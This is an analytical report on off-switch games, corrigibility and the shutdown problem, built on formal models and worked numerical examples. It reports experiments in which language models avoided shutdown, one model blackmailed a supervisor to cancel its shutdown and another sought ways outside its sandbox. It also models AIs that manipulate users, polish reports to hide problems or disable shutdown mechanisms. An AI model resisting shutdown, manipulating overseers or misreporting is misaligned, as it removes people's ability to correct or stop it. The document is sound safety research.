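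In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) sets separate penalties for asking and for overseeing, and applies the overseeing penalty only if the human steps in. In the +6/−2 example, if the penalty is 0.4 for asking and 1 for stepping in, waiting lowers the payoff by 0.9 on average, because the human steps in half the time. Waiting is still just worthwhile.

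Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks permission before every small action, such as picking up a mug or rinsing a plate. It would almost never do anything unwanted, but it would need so much attention that nobody would use it. The best robot in their model therefore sometimes acts without asking. Asking once about a whole plan would save time, but people find long plans harder to judge, and the more mistakes they make, the more reason the robot has to ignore their answers. Breaking the plan into simple steps makes the answers more reliable but requires more questions.

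Freedman and Gleave doubt that acting without asking is always a failure. The robot still values the human's feedback and still shuts down if told to. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and note that in their examples, AIs that ignored a shutdown command usually paused or acted cautiously instead of carrying out the rejected plan. Neth is less reassured, because a single failure to defer could do permanent harm, as in Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

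An AI can still have reason to ask before risking such harms, even if asking lowers its payoff. Suppose an action is worth 6 with a probability of 99% and −500 with a probability of 1%. Acting yields 0.94 on average and waiting for a rational human yields 5.94, so the AI would ask if doing so lowered its payoff by no more than 5, although it is 99% sure of the answer. But an AI that has overlooked the 1% would see no reason to ask.

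## A human instruction that the AI sees before it acts

In the off-switch game, the AI can act without asking for the human's verdict. Reversing the observation arrow removes that option, because the human says "go" or "stop" first. The AI hears the instruction and then either acts or does nothing. As before, the action is worth U to both sides, doing nothing is worth 0, and only the human knows U.

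The AI does not have to follow the instruction. Its only reason to do so is that the instruction carries information about U, so deference has become a response incentive.

### When "stop" is worth obeying

Here is the invented +6/−2 example with the order reversed. The two values are equally likely, and the human gives the wrong instruction with probability e in either case. After "stop", the action is good with probability e, so its expected value is

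6e − 2(1 − e) = 8e − 2.

The AI obeys if this is not positive, that is, if e is at most ¼. After "go", the expected value is 6 − 8e, and the AI acts unless e is above ¾.

An AI that follows both instructions gets ½ × (6 − 8e) = 3 − 4e on average, and one that acts regardless gets 2. These equal the payoffs from waiting and from acting at once in the AI-first game, so the AI again stops deferring at e = ¼. When e is between ¼ and ¾, it acts whatever the instruction, so it has no response incentive on the instruction, even though the graph still contains the path that incentive requires.

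An AI can have reason to ignore an instruction that is probably right. The confident hotel assistant is 90% sure that its user wants the booking. If the user gives the wrong instruction 2% of the time, then in 1,000 cases the user says "don't book" 116 times and is right in 98 of them. Booking anyway loses 5 on average in each of those 98 cases, or 490 in total, but gains 45 on average in each of the other 18, or 810 in total. The assistant therefore ignores every "don't book", although 84% of them are correct.

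### Why the threshold is the same

The match at ¼ is not a coincidence of the numbers. We can split the expected value of acting at once according to what the human would say:

E[U] = P(go) × E[U | go] + P(stop) × E[U | stop].

An AI that waits gets only the "go" part, because "stop" reduces the payoff to 0. Therefore

value of waiting − value of acting = −P(stop) × E[U | stop].

If acting at once is better than switching off, then in the AI-first game waiting is at least as good as acting exactly when E[U | stop] is not positive. The condition for obeying "stop" in the human-first game is the same. This holds for any distribution of U and any pattern of human mistakes.

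If the AI expects the action to be harmful on balance, its alternative to waiting is to switch itself off. Waiting is better than switching off when E[U | go] is positive, which is also when the AI would obey "go". The two conditions still coincide if the AI receives a private bonus, since the AI's own payoff can replace U. With a bonus of 1, the threshold falls to ⅛ in both orders of moves.

Reversing the order of moves therefore changes how the AI disobeys, but not the conditions under which it stops deferring. The AI that would have skipped the request now ignores the order. This may make disobedience harder to notice, because an AI that has stopped deferring skips the request every time but contradicts an order only when the human says "stop". When the human says "go", it behaves just like an obedient AI.

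### When the order matters after all

The derivation assumes that the human answers in the same way in both games. Someone who sees a specific proposal may judge it better than someone who gives an instruction in advance. If the error rate is 10% with the proposal in view and 30% without it, the AI waits for approval in one game and ignores "stop" in the other. Seeing the proposal could also make the human's judgment worse, if people tend to approve whatever a machine puts in front of them. Garber and colleagues point out that when the AI has private information, the human can learn something from its decision to wait. A human who speaks first doesn't have that information.

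The AI must also have the same information in both cases. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, and the AI learns U just after the human has spoken. If the AI has proposed the action and waited, the rules of the off-switch game require it to follow the human's answer. If it has only heard an instruction, it disobeys in the 10% of cases where the instruction is wrong.

The two games also differ if getting the human's decision uses up attention worth 0.5. In the AI-first game, the AI saves this attention by not asking, so it waits only while e is at most ⅛. In the human-first game, the human has already spent the attention, so the AI obeys while e is at most ¼. The AI therefore defers over a wider range of e when the human speaks up unprompted than when the human waits to be asked.

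If the human is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, the AI would do the opposite of what the human says, which it cannot do after waiting. The match also fails if the AI can influence the instruction before the human gives it, as in the shutdown problem.

### Why the human has a reason to teach

A human who can only say "go" or "stop" has little choice about what to reveal, but one with more options can choose an action based on what it will teach the AI. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. In the general game, both choose an action at every step and then see what the other did, so each can influence and respond to the other. In the apprenticeship version, the human acts first while the robot watches,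 and the robot later acts alone.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from their behaviour by assuming that they pursue it as efficiently as possible. But people acting efficiently can be poor teachers. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee, for example, doesn't show a robot where the spare coffee is or what to do with a pot left on the hotplate.

In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

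Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

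The human now has the control incentive. If the human had made two staples, the robot would have made 90 staples. Combining that response with the human's actual choice of one each would lower the total from 51 to 46.9. This is signalling in Pfeffer and Gal's sense, but the human has no reason to mislead the robot because they share the same payoffs.

In this example, teaching raises the total payoff, averaged over all values of θ, only from 69 to about 69.3, because the choice the human would make without trying to teach is usually informative enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer benefit in simulations where a robot learned which parts of a grid were valuable. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teaching demonstrator also visited the other good spots. With the teaching demonstrator, the robot learned the rewards more accurately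 and performed better. The robot also learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be somewhat imperfect, because many different preferences would lead a perfect demonstrator to take the same path.

People seem to teach without prompting. In the experiments reported in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), participants completed a joint task more successfully with a CIRL robot than with one that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Many said they had behaved similarly with both. One had chosen ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with both robots. The CIRL robot did better because its model of the human predicted such behaviour.

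Teaching works only if the robot interprets the lesson as the human meant it. The best pair of strategies in CIRL depends on both sides following a plan agreed in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the human to follow their part of it.

### Disobeying people who make mistakes

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives many orders. In each round, the human orders one of several actions, and the robot then carries out either that action or another. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. Only the human knows the weights, which never change, and the robot treats every order as evidence about them.

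The best robot chooses the action with the highest expected value given all the orders so far. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and that the two behave identically only if the human never makes mistakes.

That sounds much stricter than a threshold of ¼, and the difference comes from the earlier instructions. In the +6/−2 example, suppose the human said "go" yesterday and says "stop" today about the same action. If the AI believes that U has not changed and that the human's mistakes are independent, the two instructions cancel out, however rarely the human errs. The expected value returns to 2, so the AI acts, whether the human misspoke or changed their mind for a good reason.

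In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot grew less obedient as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best available choice. When the human made more mistakes, the robot took longer to learn but eventually gained more from disobeying.

All this assumes that the robot's model has the right features. Suppose a booking assistant considers only price and distance, and a user asks for a hotel exactly halfway between two others on both. No set of weights makes the middle hotel the best of the three, so the assistant will always book one of the others. The user may have wanted the middle one because it has step-free access. Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than the blindly obedient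 one. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also recommend a simpler way of learning, which picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable and ignores the robot's prior beliefs. For a human whose mistakes follow the same formula as in the off-switch game, this robot obeys the first order it gets if any weights could make that order the best choice. Misjudging how error-prone the human is doesn't change the robot's actions. The theoretically best robot has neither property.

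The simpler robot's obedience to first orders also provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the only order it heard. If it would have disobeyed many of them, this suggests that its model is wrong, and it keeps obeying permanently. A trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

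### Robots with the wrong model

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a disagreement over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers it a bug. People need a shutdown command most when something in the AI has gone wrong, but the theorems in favour of disobedience assume that the AI's beliefs about the human are correct.

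Carey's main example is a programming error. An AI chooses between a safe task worth 1 and a risky task worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the AI value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty AI takes the risky task whatever the human orders. The resulting loss of 50 in 5% of all cases lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average can't be positive, whatever orders the human gives.

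Letting the human order a shutdown partway through the risky task does not help. The faulty AI compares a value of 0 for shutting down with either 2 or 54 for continuing. However uncertain it is about which of the two is right, it will ignore the order, because both are better than 0. Uncertainty about human preferences makes an AI defer only if it includes the possibility that the human is right to order a shutdown.

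Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. In the +6/−2 example with a 10% error rate, the AI obeys "stop" only if it initially gives the action at most a 75% chance of being good. If it believes the chance is 80% when it is actually 50%, it ignores every "stop", and the average payoff falls from 2.6 to 2.

The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose would not catch every such fault. In another of Carey's examples, the human keeps choosing a good action over a bad one, but the AI's software records both as the same action. The AI therefore appears to predict the human perfectly and passes the test. From then on it always performs the bad action, so if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down again.

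Carey and Everitt later proved that a CIRL robot shuts down whenever it should if four conditions hold. The robot must know the human's preferences for certain and know everything the human observed, which means it hardly needs the instruction. It must also control whether it shuts down, and the human must never request a shutdown when continuing would be better.

Carey prefers a small, separate module that shuts the AI down on command and is simple enough for engineers to verify. In the example with the sign error, the human can then order the safe task and shut the AI down if it starts the risky one. The outcome is worth 1 if the AI works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. Such a module also enforces mistaken orders. In the +6/−2 example with a 30% error rate, always obeying "stop" yields 1.8 instead of 2, a small reduction compared with the loss of 50 that obedience guards against.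 But this protection fails if the AI can avoid the situation in which the command works, and Carey shows that a faulty AI may have reason to do so.

### Language models and orders to stop

The robots in these models disobey because they calculate that an order is probably a mistake, or that it is worth overriding anyway. A language model may also disobey because its instructions conflict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of trials.

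An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Giving the shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to carry out the shutdown. Thorstad therefore doubts that the experiment is strong evidence of resistance to clear requests. The experiment did not test whether a model would obey an order it had good reason to think mistaken, which is the case Carey and Milli and colleagues disagree about.

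Developers' reports from 2026 are less reassuring about how models respond to limits, though not necessarily to explicit stop orders. OpenAI found that a newer model often kept trying where its predecessors had stopped, and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

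## The shutdown problem: the AI acts before and after the human's request

A request to shut down usually reaches an AI partway through its work. By then the AI has done things that may have influenced the request, and it still has to decide how to respond. In the off-switch game the AI acts only before the human's decision, and in the game with instructions only after it. Carey and Everitt put both moves into one graph, whose main path is

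D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

The AI makes a first decision D₁, the human makes a request H, and then the AI makes a second decision D₂. H = 0 is a request to shut down. S records whether the AI shuts down, and S = 0 means that it has, together with any other agents it has created. U is the human's utility. Carey and Everitt fix the human's rule for choosing H in advance, but it can be any rule, including a foolish one.

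The AI therefore moves before the human at D₁ and after the human at D₂. It can have a control incentive on the request at D₁ and a response incentive on the request at D₂.

### Two ways to resist

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) started from rational agents' default incentives to resist correction. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) describes the narrower shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The first requirement applies to D₂ and the second to D₁. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, because it may be good for an AI to encourage shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

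A theorem by Thornley, which Thorstad examines, concerns D₁, where an agent can leave the shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Under six assumptions about its preferences, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably causes the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Designers might be able to build an agent that does care about interfering, so the theorem does not show that every capable AI will resist shutdown.

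Thorstad also discusses a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues that shows resistance at D₁. Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Claude tried to change the request, whereas the models in Schlatter and colleagues' maths experiment kept working after a warning that they were about to shut down. Both experiments used artificial situations, so they are better evidence that each kind of resistance can occur than of how often it does.

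### A chatbot that can manipulate and disobey

Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot and a user who is equally likely to benefit from the conversation or be harmed by it. If the chatbot leaves the user alone, users who benefit ask it to continue and users who are harmed ask it to stop. If it manipulates the user, both groups ask for the opposite. The chatbot receives the request and then continues or stops. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who benefits and −1 to one who is harmed, and stopping is worth 0.

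Suppose the chatbot leaves users alone and obeys them. It continues with those who benefit and stops for the rest, so the average payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Now suppose it manipulates every user into reversing their request, then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so it again continues only with users who benefit, and the average is still ½.

Both policies serve the user, but Carey and Everitt also imagine a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. If that chatbot can ignore the shutdown request, it continues either way, so it has no reason to manipulate anyone. If its developers make it obey the request at D₂, it has an incentive to manipulate users at D₁, because those who would ask it to stop would otherwise leave. If we add to the example that the chatbot can tell which users the conversation is harming, it gains by manipulating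 exactly those users. Every conversation then continues, and the users' average payoff falls from ½ to 0.

Whether an agent has an incentive at one decision can depend on the rule it follows at another. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates this with a two-digit combination lock, where someone has a reason to get the second digit right only if they entered the first correctly. If we treat all the other decisions as chance nodes, the path test can still rule out an incentive, whatever rules the agent follows at those decisions.

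### What the human would lose by going first

Placing the request before D₁ would remove the AI's control incentive on it. But the human would then have to make the request without seeing anything the AI had done.

In the invented +6/−2 example, suppose the human can tell whether the action is good only by watching the AI's first steps. If those steps are reliable evidence, the human stops the bad actions and gets 3 on average. If the arrow is reversed, the human has to decide before the AI starts and knows only that the action is worth 2 on average, so they say "go" and get 2. They would also get 2 if they watched first but the AI made every start look equally promising, so reversing the arrow loses them as much as completely uninformative early conduct would. Reversing it is still worthwhile if the AI would otherwise mislead people into approving bad actions and stopping good ones.

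The chatbot example doesn't show this drawback because its users already know whether the conversation is good for them, so the arrow from the chatbot's first decision to their request represents only distortion. But an overseer who learns about an AI by watching it work depends on the same arrow for evidence.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Since the arrow has to stay, Carey and Everitt give three conditions that the AI and the human must meet for the human to be better off.

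**Obedience** means that the AI shuts down if the human requests it:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

The "do" means that an outside intervention sets the request, whatever the human would have asked for. An obedient AI must therefore comply even with requests that nobody would have made. Without this requirement, an AI that talked everyone out of asking would count as obedient. *ShutdownMod* (2026) comes close to testing this condition, since it issues shutdown requests at different points during tasks from existing agent benchmarks.

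**Vigilance** means that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, the AI's actual policy is worse on average than shutting it down. They may also request shutdown when they don't need to.

**Caution** means that shutting the AI down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, the value of a neutral outcome. This condition prevents an AI from making itself indispensable. Suppose an AI takes over a hospital's power supply and runs it badly. Letting it continue is worth −5, and shutting it down is worth −10 (invented numbers). A vigilant human would let it continue, so an obedient AI would receive no shutdown request, yet the human would be worse off than if the AI had never started.

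Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets all three conditions, and they prove that any such policy gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any situation the human could be in when making the request, and suppose that what the AI is going to do there is worse on average than shutting down.
2. A vigilant human then requests shutdown, and an obedient AI shuts down. What the AI is going to do is therefore to shut down, which cannot be worse than shutting down. The supposition was false.
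3. So in every situation the human does at least as well as they would if the AI shut down.
4. Forcing a shutdown does not change what the human knew beforehand, so each situation keeps its probability. Averaging over all of them gives E[U] ≥ E[U with S set to 0].
5. By caution, the right-hand side is at least 0.

The guarantee is modest because it permits manipulation as long as the AI does enough good to make up for it. In Carey and Everitt's example, an AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would have no reason to stop it, since letting it continue is better on balance than shutting it down.

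The guarantee depends on the human as much as on the AI. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so an AI can accept correction and still do harm, or resist correction and still do good. Nayebi's proposed AI has five separate payoffs, with the most weight on deferring to the human and the least on its task, so it waits for the human even where an ordinary maximizer would not. To show that people benefit, however, Nayebi reuses Carey and Everitt's proof and assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm.

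### Doing what people want and doing what they ask

An AI might also shut down at the right times without waiting for a request. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if the AI shuts down in every situation where the human, given what they know, would be better off if it did. Such an AI needs less supervision, and if it is also cautious, the human again gets at least 0 on average. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but some shutdown aligned policies are not shutdown instructable, such as that of the chatbot that manipulates users and does the opposite of what they ask.

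To separate it from the obedient chatbot, suppose users come to care only about being obeyed, gaining 1 whenever the chatbot does what they ask and losing 1 whenever it doesn't. The table, calculated for this report, applies Carey and Everitt's definitions to four policies. The last two columns give the user's average payoff before and after the change.

| Policy | Obedient? | User vigilant? | Original values | User wants only to be obeyed |
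|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone, obey | Yes | Yes | ½ | 1 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | No | Yes | ½ | −1 |
| Manipulate, obey | Yes | No | −½ | 1 |
| Leave alone, never stop | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The user counts as vigilant in the second row because the chatbot already stops whenever they would need it to, so they never need to ask. In the third row, users harmed by the conversation ask the chatbot to continue, and it harms them by obeying. Vigilance here refers to the original values.

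The second row falls to −1 when the user's values change, while a chatbot that always shut down would get 0, because half the requests are for shutdown. Carey and Everitt, following Alex Turner, call a policy *non-obstructive* if, after a change in the human's values and behaviour, the human would still do at least as well as under shutdown. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if the AI is obedient and the human is vigilant. The result doesn't require caution, so an AI that has made itself indispensable can still count as non-obstructive.

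An AI that acts on what it believes people want is therefore safe only to the extent that this belief is accurate. The two approaches become more alike when the AI is uncertain. Carey and Everitt consider a cautious AI that decides whether it shuts down and doesn't always do so. They show that if this AI thinks shutdown might be better whenever the human requests it or isn't vigilant, it can be shutdown aligned only by keeping the human vigilant and obeying the requests that actually arise. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning aims at shutdown alignment, and it leads to obedience only under conditions like these.

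*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker standard, which counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down. This leaves out much of what happens at D₁. As the paper acknowledges, an agent can meet this standard even if it resists for a while or influences the decision inappropriately, which shutdown instructability does not allow.

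### Utility indifference

Thornley's theorem says that an agent interferes with the button when it prefers one outcome to the other, which suggests removing the preference. *Utility indifference*, a method that Stuart Armstrong proposed and Soares and colleagues developed, does this by paying the AI compensation. The AI has a normal reward R_N for its task and a shutdown reward R_S for shutting down. If the human requests shutdown, it gets R_S plus

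E[R_N | no request] − E[R_S | request].

The AI then expects the same total whether or not the request comes. (Carey and Everitt's printed algorithm adds the compensation to R_N, but the totals match only if it is added to R_S.) At D₁, the AI maximizes E[R_N | no request], so it plans as though nobody will ask it to shut down.

Indifference removes the AI's usual incentive to prevent a shutdown request, but it also leaves the AI with no reason to prepare for one. Suppose the AI's work is worth 10 and it could gain another 0.1 by using parts of the shutdown mechanism for something else. Because it plans as if no request will come, it compares 10.1 with 10 and takes the mechanism apart. Carey raised this possibility in his 2017 paper on incorrigibility. An indifferent AI may also create other agents that nobody can shut down, or fail to tell the human what they need to know.

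Conditioning on "no request" also gives the AI a reason to influence whether a request comes. Suppose, in another invented example, that the AI learns before the request whether its task will be worth 10 or 0, and both are equally likely. If requests come at random, the average value of the task when there is no request is 5. But if the AI provokes a shutdown whenever the task is worth 0, the average rises to 10, because "no request" then occurs only when the task is worth 10. The compensation rises with the average, so the AI gains by provoking these shutdowns, which breaks Thornley's rule against causing the button to be pressed.

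Carey and Everitt prove a limited positive result. With a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, a utility-indifferent AI obeys the requests that actually arise, provided that:

- its best plan for a world without requests leaves the human vigilant
- that plan also leaves shutdown possible
- the human might make either request whatever the AI does
- shutting down is harmless on average

The conditions assume most of what a designer would want the method to achieve. In particular, the AI's payoff gives it no incentive to keep the human vigilant.

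### Causal indifference

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, replaces the conditional expectations with interventions. The AI maximizes

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)].

The AI prepares for both possible requests, but it chooses as if its actions could not affect which one the human makes. Its objective is path-specific, of the kind Farquhar and colleagues proposed for recommender systems, with the path from D₁ to H removed.

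With this objective, the AI behaves better in both invented examples. If it loses more than 0.1 by failing to shut down, it keeps the shutdown mechanism, because half of its objective concerns a world where it needs one. It also gains nothing by provoking requests on bad days, because the objective sets the request from outside, regardless of what the day is like. For the same reason, it avoids creating agents that it could not shut down. Carey and Everitt show that the AI is fully shutdown instructable if some obedient policy exists and the policies that maximize its objective are cautious and keep the human vigilant.

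That last condition can fail because an AI can mislead people without having any interest in their request. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +6 or −20 to the human, who relies on the AI's progress report to learn which. The AI earns a small reward for making reports read well, and polishing a report hides the problem in half of the bad cases. With honest reports, the human gets ½ × 6 = 3 on average. With polished reports, a human who trusts them also approves the bad actions whose problems are hidden. These make up a quarter of all cases, so the average payoff falls by ¼ × 20 = 5, to −2. Someone who knew how the AI wrote its reports would refuse every time and get 0.

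Neither kind of indifference stops the AI from polishing the report, since it does so for the direct reward. Carey and Everitt give an example with the same structure, in which manipulation is itself rewarded and both methods fail. Users' interests drift under a path-specific recommender for a similar reason.

Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes two further problems. Her version uses a hidden mechanism that very rarely blocks the button and equally rarely presses it. The AI optimizes only for those rare cases, in which a person's attempt to press the button has no effect on whether it goes down. It therefore plans as though the attempt and the button's movement were unrelated, and will accept bad bets, such as betting that someone will push the button without it going down, which almost never happens.

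The other problem is that if people push the button and it fails, they may try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. Half of the AI's objective is to do its normal task in worlds where the button has failed. It therefore has a reason to prevent this resistance, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically, even though it no longer has an incentive to influence the request itself.

### Making the conditions into constraints

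Carey and Everitt's own algorithm considers only policies that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution, and chooses the one that earns the AI the most reward. If any such policy exists, the chosen policy is shutdown instructable by definition.

The constraints prevent the AI from misleading the human into allowing something worse than shutdown, but they don't remove any incentive. An AI that gets more utility by staying on still has a reason to influence the request, and the constraints allow it to do so in any way that leaves the human vigilant.

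The constraints are hard to specify for the AI because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. If developers could write that utility down, they could have the AI maximize it and would have much less need for a shutdown request. If they write it down wrongly, the AI may satisfy the wrong constraints, and the purpose of corrigibility was to correct such mistakes.

The proof requires vigilance with probability 1, but approximations may be good enough. Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, training the AI to explain the plan's consequences, and examining its internal workings for signs of lying. To encourage caution, developers could penalize large or irreversible effects without knowing exactly what people value. None of these methods guarantees vigilance. In his thesis a year later, Carey still listed as an open problem how to give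 an AI an incentive to tell its overseer everything they need to know.

### Observing an order and being overridden by it

So far, shutdown has depended on the AI's decision at D₂. But Carey and Everitt keep D₂ separate from S, because an AI can decide to obey and still fail to shut down. For example, it may have created other agents at D₁ that it can no longer stop. The human's request can also shut the AI down without its agreement, as when someone unplugs a robot.

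In the graph, pulling the plug is an arrow from H directly to S, whereas the observation arrow from H to D₂ only gives the AI information. If the direct arrow always works, the obedience condition holds whatever the AI's rule is, even without the observation arrow. The AI need not believe the request is right or have any incentive to respond to it. An error in the AI's goals or beliefs, such as the sign error in Carey's earlier example, therefore cannot make it disobey at D₂.

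*The Law of Stop* (2026) bases a regulatory proposal on this. It argues that designers cannot guarantee a stop from inside the agent, so regulators should rely on limits on what a system may do before anyone needs to stop it, and on external layers that work without its cooperation.

A reliable external switch makes a response incentive at D₂ unnecessary, but it can strengthen the control incentive at D₁. The chatbot that maximizes conversation time has no reason to manipulate users if it can ignore them, but if they can cut it off, it has the same reason to manipulate them as the chatbot whose developers made it obey. It may also gain by disabling the switch or moving its work elsewhere.

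How an AI learns affects whether it acts on that incentive. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong modelled an off switch as an interruption that forces the agent to change its policy. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this work showed that some learning algorithms still learn the policy that would be best without interruptions, given some limits on how often interruptions occur. Such an agent does not learn to avoid the switch merely because people used it during training.

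The switch must also produce the shutdown that people want. Cutting the power to an AI that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other agents may achieve little. Carey and Everitt think an AI should ideally shut down by ending its influence on the world and responsibly returning control to the user. Even if people can stop the machine by unplugging it, an orderly handover may still require the AI to receive the request and cooperate.

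## Off-switch games in which each side has private information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that the AI knows, but real overseers are seldom so well informed. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in their partially observable off-switch game, where each side sees only part of the situation. They still assume that both sides receive the same payoff, that asking the human doesn't lower it, and that the human makes no mistakes. As before, the AI can act at once, switch itself off or wait for the human to decide.

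The arrow between the two decisions still runs from the AI to the human, but the arrows from facts to decisions are different, and they matter just as much for whether the AI defers.

### The file-deletion game

A user wants an AI to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The AI writes code for the job and checks it. Legacy code works only on version 1.0 and modern code only on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which kind it has written. The four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff to both sides if the code runs. If it doesn't run, both get 0.

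| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code does little harm on the newer one.

If the AI always asks, its requests give the user no information about the code, so the user must decide based on the version alone. On version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the user allows it. The average payoff is ½ × 2 = 1.

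Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while the user answers as before. Legacy code contributes (3 − 1)/4 = ½ and modern code contributes 5/4, for a total of 7/4. Every other pair of decision rules gives a lower total. An AI can therefore have reason to act without consulting a human, even if the human is perfectly rational and has exactly the same goals.

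This is because the user refuses to let code run on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0. Both answers are right for modern code but wrong for legacy code, which works on 1.0 and fails on 2.0. The user would answer differently for legacy code if they could tell it apart from modern code, but they can't.

### What a request tells the user

If the AI asks only about modern code and the user knows this, the user can infer from a request that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues describe waiting as implicit communication that can carry one bit of information.

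In the file-deletion game, that bit only makes the user surer of an answer they would have given anyway. Such a bit can change the answer in another of Garber and colleagues' examples, where the user sees one digit and the AI sees another, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. Acting is worth 2 if the digits differ and −1 if they match. A user who considered only their own digit would always allow the action, since it is worth ½ on average. Under the best joint plan, the AI acts at once when it sees a 1 and asks when it sees a 2. A user who sees a 2 and receives a request knows that the digits match, and refuses. This raises the average payoff from ½ to ¾.

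Both sides have to agree on what a request means, and sharing the same payoffs does not guarantee that they will settle on the better meaning. The file-deletion game has a second equilibrium, worked out here from the payoff table, in which the AI asks only about legacy code. The user allows the request on 1.0 and refuses it on 2.0. The AI has no reason to start asking about modern code, because the user would then allow modern code on 1.0, where it crashes the system. The average payoff is only ¾, but neither side can raise it by changing its own rule alone. Garber and colleagues study the best pair of rules and assume that the two sides find it.

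### Who reports to whom

The problem disappears if either side can report what it knows before the AI chooses. If the user reports the version, the AI knows both facts, so it runs legacy code on 1.0 and modern code on 2.0 without needing to ask. The average payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If the AI reports the code type instead, the user knows both facts, so the AI always waits and the user allows the code in the same two cases.

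| Who reports first | What the AI does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the AI always has to wait | Always waits | 1 |
| Nobody | Runs legacy code, asks about modern code | 7/4 |
| The user reports the version | Decides alone | 2 |
| The AI reports the code type | Always waits | 2 |

In the last two rows, the same code runs on the same machines for the same payoff, but in one the user never gets to stop the AI, and in the other the AI never acts without permission. Based on payoffs alone, a designer has no reason to prefer either. But a designer who suspected a mistake in the AI's goals, such as the sign error in Carey's example, would have a strong reason to let the AI report and the user decide.

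Both results follow from a theorem about redundant observations. One agent's observations are redundant if they add no information about the state of the world beyond what the other agent has observed, even if that other agent doesn't know everything. If the AI's observations are redundant, at least one best pair of rules has the AI always wait, and if the human's are redundant, at least one has the AI never wait. In the original off-switch game, the AI's observations are redundant.

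A corollary is that an agent with enough different messages to report everything it has observed can make its own observations redundant, so the other agent can take all the decisions.

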